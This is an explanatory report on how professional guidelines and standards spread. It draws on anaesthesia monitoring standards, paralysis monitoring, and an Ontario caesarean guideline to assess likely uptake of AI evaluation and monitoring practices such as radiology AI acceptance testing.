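# How professional guidelines and standards drive adoption of AI evaluation and monitoring practices

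## Guidelines, standards and how uptake is measured

Professional societies and standards organisations publish recommendations on how to do technical work safely, but they mostly cannot enforce them. Anaesthetists' societies recommend how to monitor patients during surgery, engineering bodies write safety codes for machinery, and a growing number of organisations publish guidance on artificial intelligence (AI). Some recommendations have become routine practice, while others have many signatories but are little followed. The record of older recommendations is the best evidence available on whether guidance to test AI systems before release and monitor them afterwards will change what developers and users do.

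### Guidelines, standards, certificates and laws

A guideline is a recommendation on good practice from a professional or expert body, and it leaves room for judgement. For example, a US guideline recommends that doctors vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B, but a doctor may depart from it with reason in a particular case.

A standard is formally defined as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use (definition reproduced by HZN, the Croatian standards body). This definition also covers many guidelines, but in practice compliance with a standard is easier to check. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how an organisation should manage its AI systems, contains requirements that an auditor can check one at a time. It is voluntary unless a law, a contract or an employer makes it binding.

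ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO does not issue certificates itself. A software company that pays an auditing firm to examine it against ISO/IEC 42001, and passes, receives a certificate from that firm. In accreditation, a national accreditation body examines the auditing firm and formally recognises that it is competent and works to international rules. Accreditation is optional for auditing firms, so two certificates for the same standard may have involved quite different levels of scrutiny. In health care, accreditation also refers to the formal recognition of hospitals that meet set conditions.

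Laws apply to people whether or not they agree. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run quality and risk management systems, and to keep running them after the product reaches the market.

Experts from industry, government and research write most international standards, but countries vote on them. ISO's members are national standards bodies. ISO starts a new standard with a three-month ballot, in which a simple majority of the relevant committee's participating members must approve the proposal and at least five must nominate experts. Those experts then draft the text, acting in a personal capacity according to ISO's guide for delegates. The committee comments on successive drafts until it reaches consensus. All full ISO members then have three months to comment and vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members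 favour it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. A final two-month ballot applies the same thresholds, but the committee can skip it if the earlier vote succeeds (Standards Norway, 2024). This procedure produces a text acceptable to many countries, but it takes time. *AI governance and standards* (2025), an International Chamber of Commerce policy paper that argues for wider use of standards, concedes that standard-setting is often slow compared with the pace of AI.

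Professional societies have a shorter route to the people their guidelines address. The American College of Radiology (ACR) drafted a guideline on AI in medical imaging with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, and invited members of both to comment by 26 September 2025 (AuntMinnie, *ACR issues draft of AI practice parameters, technical standards*, 2025). The ACR Council approved the text at its next annual meeting (ACR, 2026). Many of the people the guideline addresses belong to the body that adopted it, which is seldom true of companies covered by an ISO standard.

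### AI evaluation and AI monitoring in one system

AI evaluation means testing a system's capabilities, accuracy or safety. For example, a program might flag CT scans of the head that may show bleeding, so that a radiologist looks at them sooner. Before release, the developer runs it on scans with known diagnoses and measures its sensitivity (the share of bleeds it catches) and its specificity (the share of scans without a bleed that it correctly does not flag). A hospital can repeat the test on its own past scans before using the program, which radiologists call acceptance testing. They test again because AI does not necessarily perform in a given practice as it did in tests before marketing, according to Wald, a representative of the American College of Radiology quoted in Fornell's *American College of Radiology expands tools to help practices evaluate imaging AI*.

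AI monitoring is the continued observation of a system in use. Here the hospital would compare the program's flags with the radiologists' final reports every month and look for a fall in accuracy. Accuracy can fall even when the program hasn't changed, because of new scanners, altered scanning protocols or a different mix of patients. The developer may also change the program through an update. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025), which proposes a framework for radiology departments, therefore makes surveillance after deployment a separate phase, following validation, deployment and an assessment of the tool's value.

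A recommendation on evaluation might require the hospital to test the program on a sample of local scans, set a minimum accuracy in advance and record who approved its use. This task ends with a document. A recommendation on monitoring would require a named person, a steady supply of confirmed diagnoses to compare against, and a threshold at which the hospital investigates or switches off the program. This work has no end date, and outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone still does it. The ACR guideline covers both local acceptance testing and real-world performance monitoring. For a general-purpose chatbot, evaluation also covers dangerous capabilities, and monitoring also covers misuse by customers.

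Methods for monitoring are also less settled. NIST, the US standards agency, held three workshops for practitioners in 2025 through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation and reviewed the literature. The resulting report, *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), quotes practitioners who repeatedly asked for guidance on how to monitor deployed systems. When a body recommends monitoring before the field has agreed what competent monitoring involves, adopters have wide latitude in what they count as compliance.

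### From publication to effect

Pathman and colleagues, in *The awareness-to-adherence model of the steps to clinical guideline compliance* (1996), proposed that after a clinical guideline is published, doctors must become aware of it, then agree with it, then decide to adopt it, and then adhere to it regularly at the appropriate times. *Design Process and Utilization of a Novel Clinical Decision Support System*, a later study that applied the model to the treatment of nerve pain, treats adoption as an intention to use the practice and adherence as its observed use. The distinction matters when an organisation can adopt a practice by signing a policy, because it may sign the policy without following the practice.

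Pathman's group tested the model with a postal survey of 3,014 family doctors and paediatricians in nine US states, about two-thirds of whom replied. For the recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B, 98.4% of respondents knew of it, 70.4% agreed with it, 77.7% had adopted it and 30.1% adhered to it. For the recommendation to use a newer type of whooping cough vaccine for the later doses, the figures were 89.8%, 66.5%, 46.3% and 35.2%. Adherence was similar for the two recommendations, but doctors dropped off at different stages. Most doctors adopted the hepatitis B recommendation, but most of those adopters did not follow it consistently. More than half had not adopted the whooping cough recommendation, but most of those who had also adhered to it.

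Eleven percent of the doctors adopted the hepatitis B recommendation without agreeing with it. This was the one notable departure from the model, which otherwise fitted about 88% of doctors at every step. It matters somewhat for voluntary standards, because an employer or a large customer can get people to adopt a practice they think unnecessary.

A hypothetical example shows how losses compound. Suppose that a standards body recommends monthly accuracy checks to 1,000 hospitals using AI. If 90% are aware of the recommendation, 80% of these agree, 60% of these adopt and 70% of these adhere, the numbers run 900, 720, 432 and 302:

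0.90 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.70 ≈ 0.30

In this example, about 30% of the hospitals follow the recommendation, although no single step lost more than 40% of the hospitals that reached it. Pathman's percentages, by contrast, are shares of all respondents, so multiplying them together would be a mistake. Uptake, the share of those addressed who adopt, is 43%. The 13-point difference consists of hospitals that adopted the checks but do not carry them out as recommended, some because they lapsed and some because they adopted the checks only on paper. A publicity campaign that made every hospital aware would raise the share following the recommendation only to 34%, while getting nine in ten adopters to adhere would raise it to 39%.

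*Patterns of 'leakage' in the utilisation of clinical guidelines* (Mickan, Burls and Glasziou, 2011) reviewed 11 studies covering 29 recommendations and found a median adherence of 34%. Uptake fell most between adoption and adherence for drug recommendations, and between awareness and agreement for recommendations on medical management.

Adherence to a guideline does not show whether patients, workers or users are better off, because people can perfectly follow a recommendation that achieves nothing. Studies therefore need to measure outcomes as well as uptake to determine whether a guideline has any effect.

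### Ways of measuring uptake

Surveys are a cheap and common way to learn whether people know of a recommendation and agree with it, but they are much worse at showing what people do. In *Evidence of self-report bias in assessing adherence to guidelines*, Adams, Soumerai and colleagues (1999) searched 326 studies of guideline adherence and found 10 that allowed a comparison between what clinicians reported and an objective measure, such as medical records, prescriptions or visits by actors posing as patients. Self-reports gave the higher figure in 87% of 37 comparisons, and the median overstatement was 27 percentage points. Adams and colleagues point out that this error is larger than the improvement achieved by many efforts to implement guidelines. A campaign that only taught people the right answer could therefore look successful in a survey.

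Social pressure is their leading explanation. Two of the few comparisons without overstatement came from general practitioners who apparently did not know the guideline, so they had no approved answer to give. This is suggestive, but it rests on a single study in Pakistan. *Patterns of 'leakage'* found that clinicians follow no more than a third of recommendations, but *Improving effectiveness of clinical medicine* notes that this finding also depends on self-report, by clinicians and patients. The true figure may well be lower.

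Records of prescriptions, bills or treatment don't depend on memory and are less distorted by the wish to please. They miss work that nobody wrote down, such as a breast examination that a doctor performed but did not note, and they can include entries made to satisfy a rule. They can also misrepresent a doctor's judgement. *Beyond the threshold* describes a doctor who consults a guideline, rightly concludes that it does not apply to the patient and departs from it, which a count of overt adherence would record as a failure.

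Direct observation comes closest to measuring actual behaviour, but people who know they are being watched may behave better than usual, and observers are expensive, which keeps studies small. Hrisos, Eccles and colleagues (2009), in *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, looked for studies that checked cheaper measures against trained observers, recordings or simulated patients. They found 15 reports, one of which covered three paediatricians. The accuracy of records and of patients' accounts varied widely between clinical actions, and the evidence on clinicians' self-reports was inconclusive. Their conclusions are more cautious than those of Adams and colleagues, who relied largely on records as their benchmark and acknowledged that gaps in the records would exaggerate the bias. It still seems fairly certain that self-reports overstate adherence, but the amount is uncertain,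 so it would be a mistake to subtract 27 points from the results of a survey of another profession.

Certificate counts are a convenient measure of uptake because ISO already publishes the number of valid certificates in each country for its main management-system standards. A certificate shows that an organisation satisfied an auditor, but it gives little information about what the organisation does between audits. The counts also leave out organisations that follow a standard without paying for certification. Calculating a rate of uptake would require knowing how many organisations the standard is meant for.

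Public documents, such as safety policies and test reports, are often the main source of information on private companies. An outsider can check whether a company published a policy and what it contains, but the company may not follow it, or may do work it doesn't disclose. Recognition schemes that rely on self-reports can have the same problem. ACR runs one for radiology facilities that use AI, and AHRA, an association of imaging managers, describes it as recognising organisations that "attest" to having acceptance testing and monitoring in place.

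### Why a rise after publication is weak evidence

When measured use of a practice rises after a guideline appears, it is hard to tell whether the guideline caused the rise. Committees tend to recommend what leading practitioners already do, so the practice may already have been spreading and would have continued to without the guideline. Equipment may have become cheaper in the same years, or a scandal or lawsuit may have frightened people into changing. Record-keeping may have improved while the practice stayed the same. This difficulty arises with pulse oximetry, the clip-on measurement of blood oxygen that anaesthetists took up in the 1980s.

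Measurements from several years before a guideline's publication help show whether it changed practice, because they reveal the earlier trend. A comparison group that did not receive the recommendation helps more, but such groups are rare because anyone can read a published document. Trials therefore usually test something narrower, such as what extra effort to promote a guideline adds to publishing it. *How are generalist doctors made aware, on an ongoing basis*, a review of ways to spread guidelines among doctors, describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned clusters of clinicians either to ordinary distribution of a guideline or to a package of visits, feedback and computer reminders. Prescribing of thiazides, a class of blood pressure drug, improved significantly with the package, and no other outcome differed significantly. Because both groups had the guideline, the trial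 could not show what effect publication had by itself.

### How a voluntary recommendation gains force

Publication is seldom the only influence at work. A recommendation that its issuer cannot enforce may gain force through other people's decisions, by several routes:

- Professional norms: teachers, examiners and colleagues come to treat the practice as part of competent work.
- Liability: a court may consult a guideline when it decides whether a defendant took reasonable care. ACR cites an Arizona appeal case of 2003 in which a concurring opinion called specialty guidelines "useful in determining the duty owed", although the College's documents do not themselves establish the legal standard of care.
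- Insurance: an insurer can charge less to those who follow the practice, or refuse to cover those who do not.
- Purchasing: a customer can write a standard into its contracts. ICC urges governments to do this when they buy AI.
- Accreditation: a body that accredits hospitals or laboratories can make the practice a condition of recognition.
- Publication rules: journal editors can refuse papers that ignore a recommendation. Adams and colleagues wanted editors to reject any study that measured adherence by self-report alone.
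- Law: legislators can require a standard outright, or accept conformity with it as evidence that a company has met a broader legal duty, which European lawyers call a presumption of conformity.

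## Anaesthesia monitors: one quick uptake and one slow one

Several of these routes have influenced American anaesthetists, who received two similar recommendations from the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA). In 1986 the ASA adopted standards for monitoring patients during surgery, which encouraged the use of two new devices, the pulse oximeter and the capnograph. Within a few years most anaesthetists seem to have been using both. In 2023 the ASA recommended a device that measures whether a paralysing drug has worn off, but many anaesthetists still don't use one. Anaesthetists have to repeat both kinds of monitoring with every patient, so the two cases are more relevant to monitoring AI systems than to testing them before release.

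### The Harvard and ASA standards

Until the 1960s an anaesthetist monitored the patient with a blood pressure cuff, an electrocardiogram (ECG), a stethoscope and close attention. Manufacturers then brought out many more devices, and practice came to vary widely, according to *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, Islam and Auerbach's evidence review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Even in the 1980s some anaesthetists left the room during an operation, with the patient on a ventilator, to take a break or fetch equipment. Eichhorn (2020), in *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety*, recalls others who looked around every five minutes or so, wrote down the vital signs and went back to the crossword. Eichhorn chaired the committee that wrote Harvard's monitoring standards and was secretary of the one that wrote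 the ASA's, so he knows the history at first hand but is hardly a neutral judge of the standards' success.

Malpractice costs were a large part of the motive. Lawsuits against American doctors had multiplied since the mid-1970s, anaesthesia accidents had led to some very large awards, and a 1982 television programme had publicised anaesthesia deaths. At Harvard's nine teaching hospitals, anaesthetists made up 3% of the faculty but accounted for over 12% of malpractice payouts. In 1985 Harvard responded with detailed minimum standards, mandatory at all nine hospitals. Eichhorn and colleagues published them in *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986) and reported that they had expected resistance but met none. They described the standards as affordable in every setting and hoped they would slow the rise in lawsuits and premiums.

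The ASA had no comparable authority over its members. Its president in 1984, Ellison Pierce, was alarmed by deaths in which an anaesthetist had put the breathing tube into the oesophagus instead of the windpipe and noticed too late. He proposed a committee on standards of care, and Eichhorn gave it Harvard's text as a template. The committee read the literature and case files from malpractice insurers, and concluded that better monitoring during operations would do the most good. The ASA's House of Delegates easily adopted the resulting standards in October 1986.

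The ASA standards required qualified anaesthesia staff to stay in the room throughout every anaesthetic and continually evaluate the patient's oxygenation, ventilation, circulation and temperature. They had to use an oxygen analyser for the gas supply, an alarm to detect a disconnected ventilator and a continuous ECG, and measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes.

The 1986 text "encouraged" the pulse oximeter and the capnograph but did not require them, although both give early warning of the accidents that worried Pierce. A pulse oximeter usually clips to a finger and shines light through it to estimate the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen. A capnograph measures the carbon dioxide in each breath out. If the breathing tube is in the oesophagus or has come loose, the carbon dioxide largely vanishes from the display within a few breaths, often well before the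 blood runs short of oxygen.

Eichhorn's *ASA Adopts Basic Monitoring Standards*, written at the time, gives the committee's reasons for not requiring pulse oximeters and capnographs at first. Its members thought it impractical to demand such expensive equipment when their main aim was to make anaesthetists more vigilant. They also doubted whether the devices performed consistently and whether manufacturers could supply enough of them. Pierce predicted that both devices would become "functional standards" anyway, and that by the end of 1988 manufacturers would have sold enough oximeters for every operating room in the country. The ASA made pulse oximetry a requirement in 1989 and capnography in later years.

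### Whether the standards caused the spread

The best-known figures on uptake come from closed malpractice claims. An analysis of the ASA's collection of these claims, published in *Anesthesiology* in 2006, found that pulse oximetry and capnography were used together in 6% of claims in 1985 and 70% in 1989. Claims normally arise only when something has gone wrong and a patient or relative seeks compensation, so they cover a tiny and unusual fraction of anaesthetics. True use would have been higher than 70% if the devices prevented injuries, because operations with both would then be under-represented among claims, and lower if claims came mostly from large hospitals with new equipment. Still, a rise of 64 percentage points in four years is too large to be an artefact of who sued. In about 2001, Islam and Auerbach described the ASA standards, which by then included both devices, as almost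 universally adopted in the United States.

Most of the rise in oximeter use took place while the ASA standards merely encouraged the devices, and the requirement arrived when their spread was already far along. This timing suggests that anaesthetists were not simply obeying an ASA rule. Eichhorn writes that a majority of American anaesthetists were already following the proposed rules in their own way, and that oximeters were coming into wider use in early 1986, months before the vote. The committee held back from requiring them partly because it expected to do so at the first revision, once their use had spread far enough.

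The standards could still have sped up adoption. An anaesthetist who wanted an oximeter could show the hospital's managers a national document that encouraged its use, and anyone who followed the committee's work could guess that a requirement was coming. Eichhorn also credits the standards with getting reluctant colleagues to comply, which is plausible for the last 10% or 20% of a profession. No one has figures for a comparable group of anaesthetists without the standards, so the size of the effect is unknown. The ASA probably codified what most members already thought was right, and hastened the spread of devices they already wanted.

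### Liability, premiums and the evidence on safety

The two committees deliberately chose the word "standards" over "guidelines" or "recommendations". Eichhorn writes that an anaesthetist who wilfully departed from the standards and injured a patient would certainly lose a malpractice case. This may overstate the legal risk, but the threat could still influence anaesthetists who believed it. It applied directly to the compulsory parts of the standards, such as staying in the room. The threat was less direct for oximeters and capnographs, but a lawyer could still ask why the defendant had not used a device that the ASA encouraged and nearby colleagues already had.

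Insurers rewarded the change mostly after it had happened. Premiums for Harvard's anaesthetists fell by 33% in 1989 alone and by 66% between 1986 and 1991. In 1990 the ASA's leaders suggested that members who followed the standards and used both devices might save money on new policies. The devices were already common by then, so lower premiums can't have started the spread, although the hope of them may have helped. High payouts are a more likely cause, because they came first and gave Harvard its reason to act.

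Eichhorn treats the fall in premiums as a kind of proof that the standards made patients safer, reasoning that insurers cut prices only when they have a financial reason to. The argument has some force, since insurers must have expected smaller payouts, but lower premiums don't show how much of the improvement came from the monitors rather than from other changes in those years. Islam and Auerbach note that other specialists gave as much credit to better training and safer drugs. They cite estimates of about 5,000 deaths a year from general anaesthesia in the United States in the 1970s and half that in the 1980s. The lower estimate comes from a paper published in 1985, so if the figures are roughly right, deaths had halved before the ASA standards existed.

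Direct evidence of benefit is weak. Eichhorn reviewed more than a million anaesthetics given at the Harvard hospitals between 1976 and 1988, and found 11 major accidents caused solely by anaesthesia. He judged that eight were preventable, because the patient had not received enough oxygen or ventilation. Only one of the 11 happened after Harvard adopted its standards in mid-1985. The other ten happened over nine and a half years, or about one a year, so the next three years would have brought about three at the old rate. The drop was not statistically significant and could easily be luck. A later review by Eichhorn, with more patients, found a more than fivefold reduction, though it too compared one period with another.

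In the largest randomised trial, Moller and colleagues assigned 20,802 surgical patients to have pulse oximetry or not. Staff detected more episodes of low blood oxygen in the patients with oximeters, but the researchers found no difference in deaths in hospital or in complications after surgery. Islam and Auerbach conclude that any benefit may be too small for a feasible study to detect. At Harvard's rate of 11 accidents per million anaesthetics, there would be about one accident in every four or five trials of this size. The trial therefore provides little evidence about rare catastrophes, but it is evidence against the idea that oximeters greatly reduce ordinary complications.

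A better trial is unlikely because, as Eichhorn points out, researchers could not ethically leave a control group unmonitored. Islam and Auerbach expect that future studies will have to include the standard monitors in every arm. They say anaesthetists adopted the devices because of the ASA standards and because the benefit seemed obvious, with some support from reports of near misses. Strong trial evidence therefore cannot explain the oximeter's quick uptake.

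### How anaesthetists measure paralysis

For many operations, anaesthetists also paralyse the patient's muscles with a neuromuscular blocking drug so that they can insert the breathing tube and the surgeon can work on a still patient. The drug has to wear off, or the anaesthetist has to reverse it with a second drug, before the patient can breathe safely without the tube. Patients who wake with some paralysis left can suffer a blocked airway or pneumonia, and staff may have to put the tube back. Elapsed time is a poor guide to whether the drug has worn off, because the same dose lasts much longer in some people than in others.

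The usual test is the train of four. A stimulator sends four small electrical pulses to a nerve, half a second apart, and a muscle (preferably one that moves the thumb) twitches in response. In a patient without the drug, all four twitches are equally strong. In a partly paralysed patient they get weaker, which anaesthetists call fade. The train-of-four ratio is the strength of the fourth twitch divided by that of the first. MPOG's *Neuromuscular Blockade* (2024), a training document from a US registry of anaesthesia records, gives an example in which the four twitches measure 100, 70, 50 and 30:

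30 ÷ 100 = 0.3

This patient is still substantially paralysed, because adequate recovery means a ratio of at least 0.9. But an anaesthetist who only counts the twitches would get the full score of four.

Anaesthetists who compare the twitches by sight or touch cannot reliably notice fade until the ratio of the fourth twitch to the first drops below about 0.4, according to *New Practice Guidelines for Neuromuscular Blockade* (Chung, Szokol and colleagues, 2023). At a ratio of 0.6 the fourth twitch is 40% weaker than the first, but the two may feel the same. A patient with a ratio anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9 can therefore be mistaken for recovered. Asking the patient to lift their head is no better. In one study that the paper cites, 80% of patients with a ratio below 0.7 could do it.

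In qualitative monitoring, anaesthetists judge the twitches by sight or touch. A quantitative monitor measures them with a sensor on the thumb or electrodes on the skin, and displays the ratio. Chung and colleagues report that studies have found residual paralysis in up to 64% of patients at the end of surgery or in the recovery room. *Incidence, risk factors, and consequences of residual neuromuscular block in the United States* (Saager, Maiese and colleagues, 2019), a study of 255 adults at ten US hospitals, concluded that qualitative monitoring and clinical judgement often missed residual paralysis.

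### Uptake of quantitative monitoring

In its guideline published in January 2023, the ASA advised anaesthetists not to rely on clinical signs alone, to prefer quantitative to qualitative monitoring, and to confirm a ratio of at least 0.9 before removing the breathing tube. The task force classed these as strong recommendations based on moderate-strength evidence. It also stated that practice guidelines are "not intended as standards or absolute requirements".

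About 18 months later, Lebak, Serafin and colleagues surveyed members of a US society for ambulatory (same-day) anaesthesia (*Neuromuscular Blockade Monitoring Practices and Barriers to Adopting Current ASA Guidelines*, 2025). Of those who replied, 85% knew of the guideline, but 51% had never used quantitative monitoring. Only 33% said they confirmed a ratio of 0.9 before removing the tube, while 92% were confident in how they managed paralysis. Lack of awareness therefore explains little of the gap between the guideline and practice.

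Only 126 of the 756 members (17%) replied. People with an interest in the subject are more likely to answer such a survey, and clinicians tend to overstate their adherence, so 33% is probably too high for ambulatory anaesthetists as a whole. It may be too low for large hospitals, which do longer operations and have more equipment. Among respondents, 62% of those in private practice had never used a quantitative monitor, compared with 40% of those in academic settings.

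More recent figures come from the records of one hospital, Albany Medical Center in New York State. Lambeth, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Compliance with Intraoperative Neuromonitoring and its Influence on Sugammadex Dosing*, examined planned keyhole and robotic operations there. Between June and August 2025, anaesthesia staff recorded a train-of-four result before reversing the paralysis in 86 of 293 cases (29%). The hospital then added a prompt to its record software that appeared an hour after the anaesthetic started. In January and February 2026, staff recorded a result before reversal in 93 of 186 cases (50%).

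These percentages include any recorded train of four, so the share with a quantitative ratio may well be lower. The prompt may also have improved note-taking more than monitoring. Staff gave a second dose of the reversal drug in 4.1% of cases before the prompt and 4.8% after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These figures do not support Lambeth and colleagues' suggestion that fewer patients needed a second dose as recording improved.

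Records can also miss checks that were done. MPOG's *Quality Committee Meeting Notes* (2026) summarise a February 2026 meeting at which several hospitals described spinal and brain operations where a separate team tests the patient's nerves and muscles. That team checks the train of four, but the anaesthetist does not enter the result, so the registry flags the case as a failure. Staff were frustrated that this made them look like poor performers.

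The Multicenter Perioperative Outcomes Group (MPOG) has tracked quantitative monitoring across its member hospitals since March 2024. Under its *NMB-05* measure, a case passes if the record contains one reading from a quantitative monitor at any point in the operation, whether or not the patient had recovered to a train-of-four ratio of 0.9. A hospital could therefore score 100% even if its patients woke partly paralysed. The registry sets no target and sends the results to departments, not to individual clinicians. The ASA has drafted a stricter measure for children, *Pediatric Neuromuscular Blockade and Quantitative Train-of-Four*, which would count only patients with a recorded ratio of at least 0.9 immediately before the tube is removed.

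Uptake can be very high where a department sets out to achieve it. *Quantitative Neuromuscular Monitoring in Clinical Practice*, by Weigel, Williams and colleagues, describes a hospital practice in which staff documented a ratio of at least 0.9 in 2 of 172 cases (1%) in November 2016 and in 250 of 269 (93%) in December 2020. The later result came two years before the ASA guideline, which Weigel later helped write. Danish anaesthetists were also using quantitative monitors before the guideline. For *Barriers and aids to routine neuromuscular monitoring and consistent reversal practice*, Thomsen, Marty and colleagues (2020) interviewed 40 of them at five hospitals in 2014 and 2015 and found that they generally used the monitors routinely. The same researchers interviewed 21 trainees at Stanford in 2017, most of whom had never used one.

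The comparison with the 1980s is therefore somewhat unfair to the 2023 guideline. The figures for pulse oximetry and capnography cover four years of claims, whereas the ambulatory survey took place only 18 months after the guideline and relied on self-report. However, American anaesthetists have had much longer than 18 months to take up quantitative monitoring. A 2018 consensus statement supported it, and most Danish clinicians had access to the devices by 2005.

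### Why one spread faster

Anaesthetists can watch an oximeter working, but they seldom see the harm that a paralysis monitor would prevent. This probably explains more of the difference in uptake than the wording or the price does, although two cases from different decades aren't enough to separate these influences cleanly.

An oximeter reading falls while the anaesthetist is watching and rises again once the problem is fixed. Residual paralysis shows up later, in the recovery room, where the patient is drowsy anyway and someone else is in charge. Trainees told Thomsen's group that they could not distinguish weakness caused by the drug from ordinary grogginess after surgery. One had never come across a patient who was still weak after passing the qualitative test, but such weakness would be easy to miss if nobody measured it. *The Relationship Between Neuromuscular Block Depth and Airway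 Retroglossal Area* cites a survey in which 2,636 European and American anaesthetists estimated that under 1% of patients have clinically significant residual paralysis, while measured rates exceed 60%. The gap is partly a matter of definition, because many patients with a ratio of 0.8 come to no noticeable harm. But it also helps explain how 92% of the ambulatory respondents could be confident when only a third of them checked for a ratio of 0.9.

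Habit reinforces this confidence. Before oximeters, anaesthetists judged oxygenation partly by the colour of the patient's skin, and with the device they soon noticed low oxygen levels they would otherwise have missed. Anaesthetists could discover their errors in judging paralysis the same way, but only if they already use a quantitative monitor. According to one trainee, some senior doctors at Stanford dismissed the published rates of residual paralysis as the result of gross negligence elsewhere.

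The evidence that monitoring improves outcomes is weak for both devices, so it doesn't explain why uptake differed. A recent systematic review, *Quantitative Neuromuscular Monitoring in General Anesthesia*, found that residual paralysis is associated with breathing problems after surgery, but that the studies do not establish that quantitative monitoring prevents them. In Weigel's practice, lung complications among inpatients fell from 2.3% to 1.3%, but this compares two periods with somewhat different patients. Anaesthetists took up pulse oximetry on evidence no better than this. They seem to demand proof mainly for devices whose value they can't see for themselves.

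The oximeter was also more convenient, needing only a clip on the finger. A quantitative monitor needs electrodes over a nerve and ideally a calibration before the paralysing drug goes in, at one of the busiest moments of the anaesthetic. The calibration takes about half a minute, but the most common type of monitor also needs a thumb that can move freely, which is awkward when the surgeon wants the patient's arms tucked in. One Danish anaesthetist described tearing off a monitor that showed complete paralysis in a patient who was awake and breathing. In a survey that Thomsen and colleagues cite, 75% of Danish anaesthetists had technical trouble at least a quarter of the time. Danish anaesthetists used the monitors anyway, so unreliability slows uptake but doesn't prevent it. Several found the monitors easier to live with once the reading appeared on the main screen beside the other vital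 signs.

Ambulatory clinicians most often named equipment (58%) and cost (51%) as barriers. Only 11% said they had seen no difference in outcomes between quantitative and qualitative monitoring, and 1% said they did not trust the equipment. These answers deserve some scepticism, since it is more comfortable to blame the budget than one's own habits. Oximeters and capnographs were also "very expensive" in 1986, yet hospitals bought them. One type of quantitative monitor needs a disposable sensor at about $27 per patient, while another can use ordinary ECG electrodes at 20 to 30 cents each. *Quantitative Monitoring Maximizes Cost-Saving Strategies When Antagonizing Neuromuscular Block With Sugammadex* estimates a net saving of $46 per case in children. That saving depended on dividing vials of the reversal drug between patients, and the estimate left out the price of the monitors, which the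 project had on loan.

Anaesthetists can't use a monitor that their hospital hasn't bought, but availability alone isn't enough. An earlier survey found that American anaesthetists with access to both kinds of monitoring were more likely to choose the qualitative kind.

The 1986 document was a "standard" and the 2023 document a "guideline", but this explains less of the difference in uptake than it seems to. During the years when oximeters and capnographs spread fastest, the 1986 document only encouraged their use, which is weaker than the strong recommendation of 2023. Lambeth and colleagues call train-of-four documentation a standard of practice under the ASA guideline, yet their hospital managed it in only 29% of cases. A formal requirement might still help bring in holdouts, as it may have done after 1989. *Patient Safety and Quantitative Neuromuscular Transmission Monitoring in 2022*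 (Caruso, Lampotang and Gravenstein, 2022) found it somewhat surprising that the basic standards still did not cover monitoring of paralysis. Eichhorn thinks it highly unlikely that the ASA will write detailed new standards of care, partly because the legal consequences are so large.

The effect of liability is harder to judge. In the 1980s a typical anaesthetic disaster left a patient brain-damaged and had an obvious culprit, whereas pneumonia some days after surgery has many possible causes. Lawsuits over residual paralysis are therefore probably rarer and harder to win. One Stanford trainee reported that senior doctors did think about defending themselves in court, and saw a recorded check of paralysis as "an easy box to check". Since a quick look at the thumb meets that need as well as a measured ratio does, fear of lawsuits may encourage anaesthetists to document some kind of test without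 encouraging them to use the better one.

Meanwhile, anaesthetists were quickly adopting a new reversal drug, sugammadex. It can reverse any depth of paralysis from the common blocking drug rocuronium, which the older drug neostigmine cannot do reliably. *Neuromuscular Blockade and Antagonism in Patients with Renal Impairment* (2025) tracked 243,944 operations on patients with poor kidney function at 48 institutions. Between 2016 and 2022, use of rocuronium with sugammadex rose from 4.4% to 95.2%. Practice guidelines did not address these patients, and the US drug regulator's label advised against sugammadex in those with severe kidney disease. Even in the patients with the worst kidney function, its use rose from 0.5% to 86.9%. Anaesthetists probably adopted it because it works quickly and makes their job easier. They may also see less need to measure paralysis when they have it, since another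 Stanford trainee thought that having sugammadex to fall back on made people more cavalier. But the recommended dose depends on the depth of paralysis, so an anaesthetist who doesn't test has to guess the dose.

Departments can change habits that a national guideline does not. Trainees in Thomsen's study said practice varied between senior doctors, and one said trainees will take the lazier option if some seniors allow it. The Medical College of Wisconsin, in *Incorporating the 2023 ASA Practice Guidelines* (2023), told its anaesthesia staff that their use of quantitative monitors was among the bottom 15 of their peer institutions, and that each of them would receive an individual report. Weigel's practice went furthest. It let staff try the equipment, showed them training videos, put a quantitative monitor in every room, added real-time alerts to the record software and made documented recovery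 an ongoing measure of professional performance. Because it took all these steps in one campaign, it is unclear which contributed most to its rise from 1% to 93%.

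## Clinical practice guidelines: how much they change care

The anaesthesia cases involve a handful of devices, and most of the evidence compares one period with another. Researchers have used better methods to study guidelines in other branches of medicine, including hundreds of randomised trials. Publishing a guideline seems to change care slowly, if at all. Reminders, feedback and other active efforts typically raise adherence by 3 to 14 percentage points. Gains have sometimes been larger, most famously where an outside body measured the practice and published the results.

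### The Canadian caesarean guideline

In the mid-1980s, most women in Ontario who had given birth by caesarean had another caesarean the next time. In June 1986, a Canadian consensus conference recommended fewer caesareans, and several professional organisations endorsed its statement. Hannah, Pierre and colleagues (1991) describe the statement as the main source of pressure on Ontario's obstetricians to change their practice. It was clear, widely distributed and nationally backed, so it was about as likely to change practice as a guideline can be without enforcement.

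Jonathan Lomas and colleagues (1989) surveyed Ontario's hospitals and obstetricians before and after the release, and compared the answers with hospital discharge data, which show how many caesareans actually took place. In the surveys, between 87% and 94% of obstetricians knew of the statement, and between 82.5% and 85% agreed with it. A third of hospitals and obstetricians said they had changed their practice because of it. Among women with a previous caesarean, obstetricians' reported rate of repeat operations fell from 72.2% to 61.1%.

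The discharge data showed that actual caesarean rates were 15% to 49% higher than the rates obstetricians reported. For example, if obstetricians reported 20 caesareans per 100 births, the true number would be between 23 and 30. Caesareans had been rising before the statement, and the trend changed only slightly afterwards.

The surveys alone would have suggested that the statement reduced repeat caesareans by 11 points. Obstetricians may have misreported their rates without lying, since few doctors keep a running count of their own operations. Some may also have misremembered the statement's recommendations, since obstetricians answered only 67% of questions about its content correctly. Their attitudes already matched the recommendations before the release, so there was little room for the statement to change their minds.

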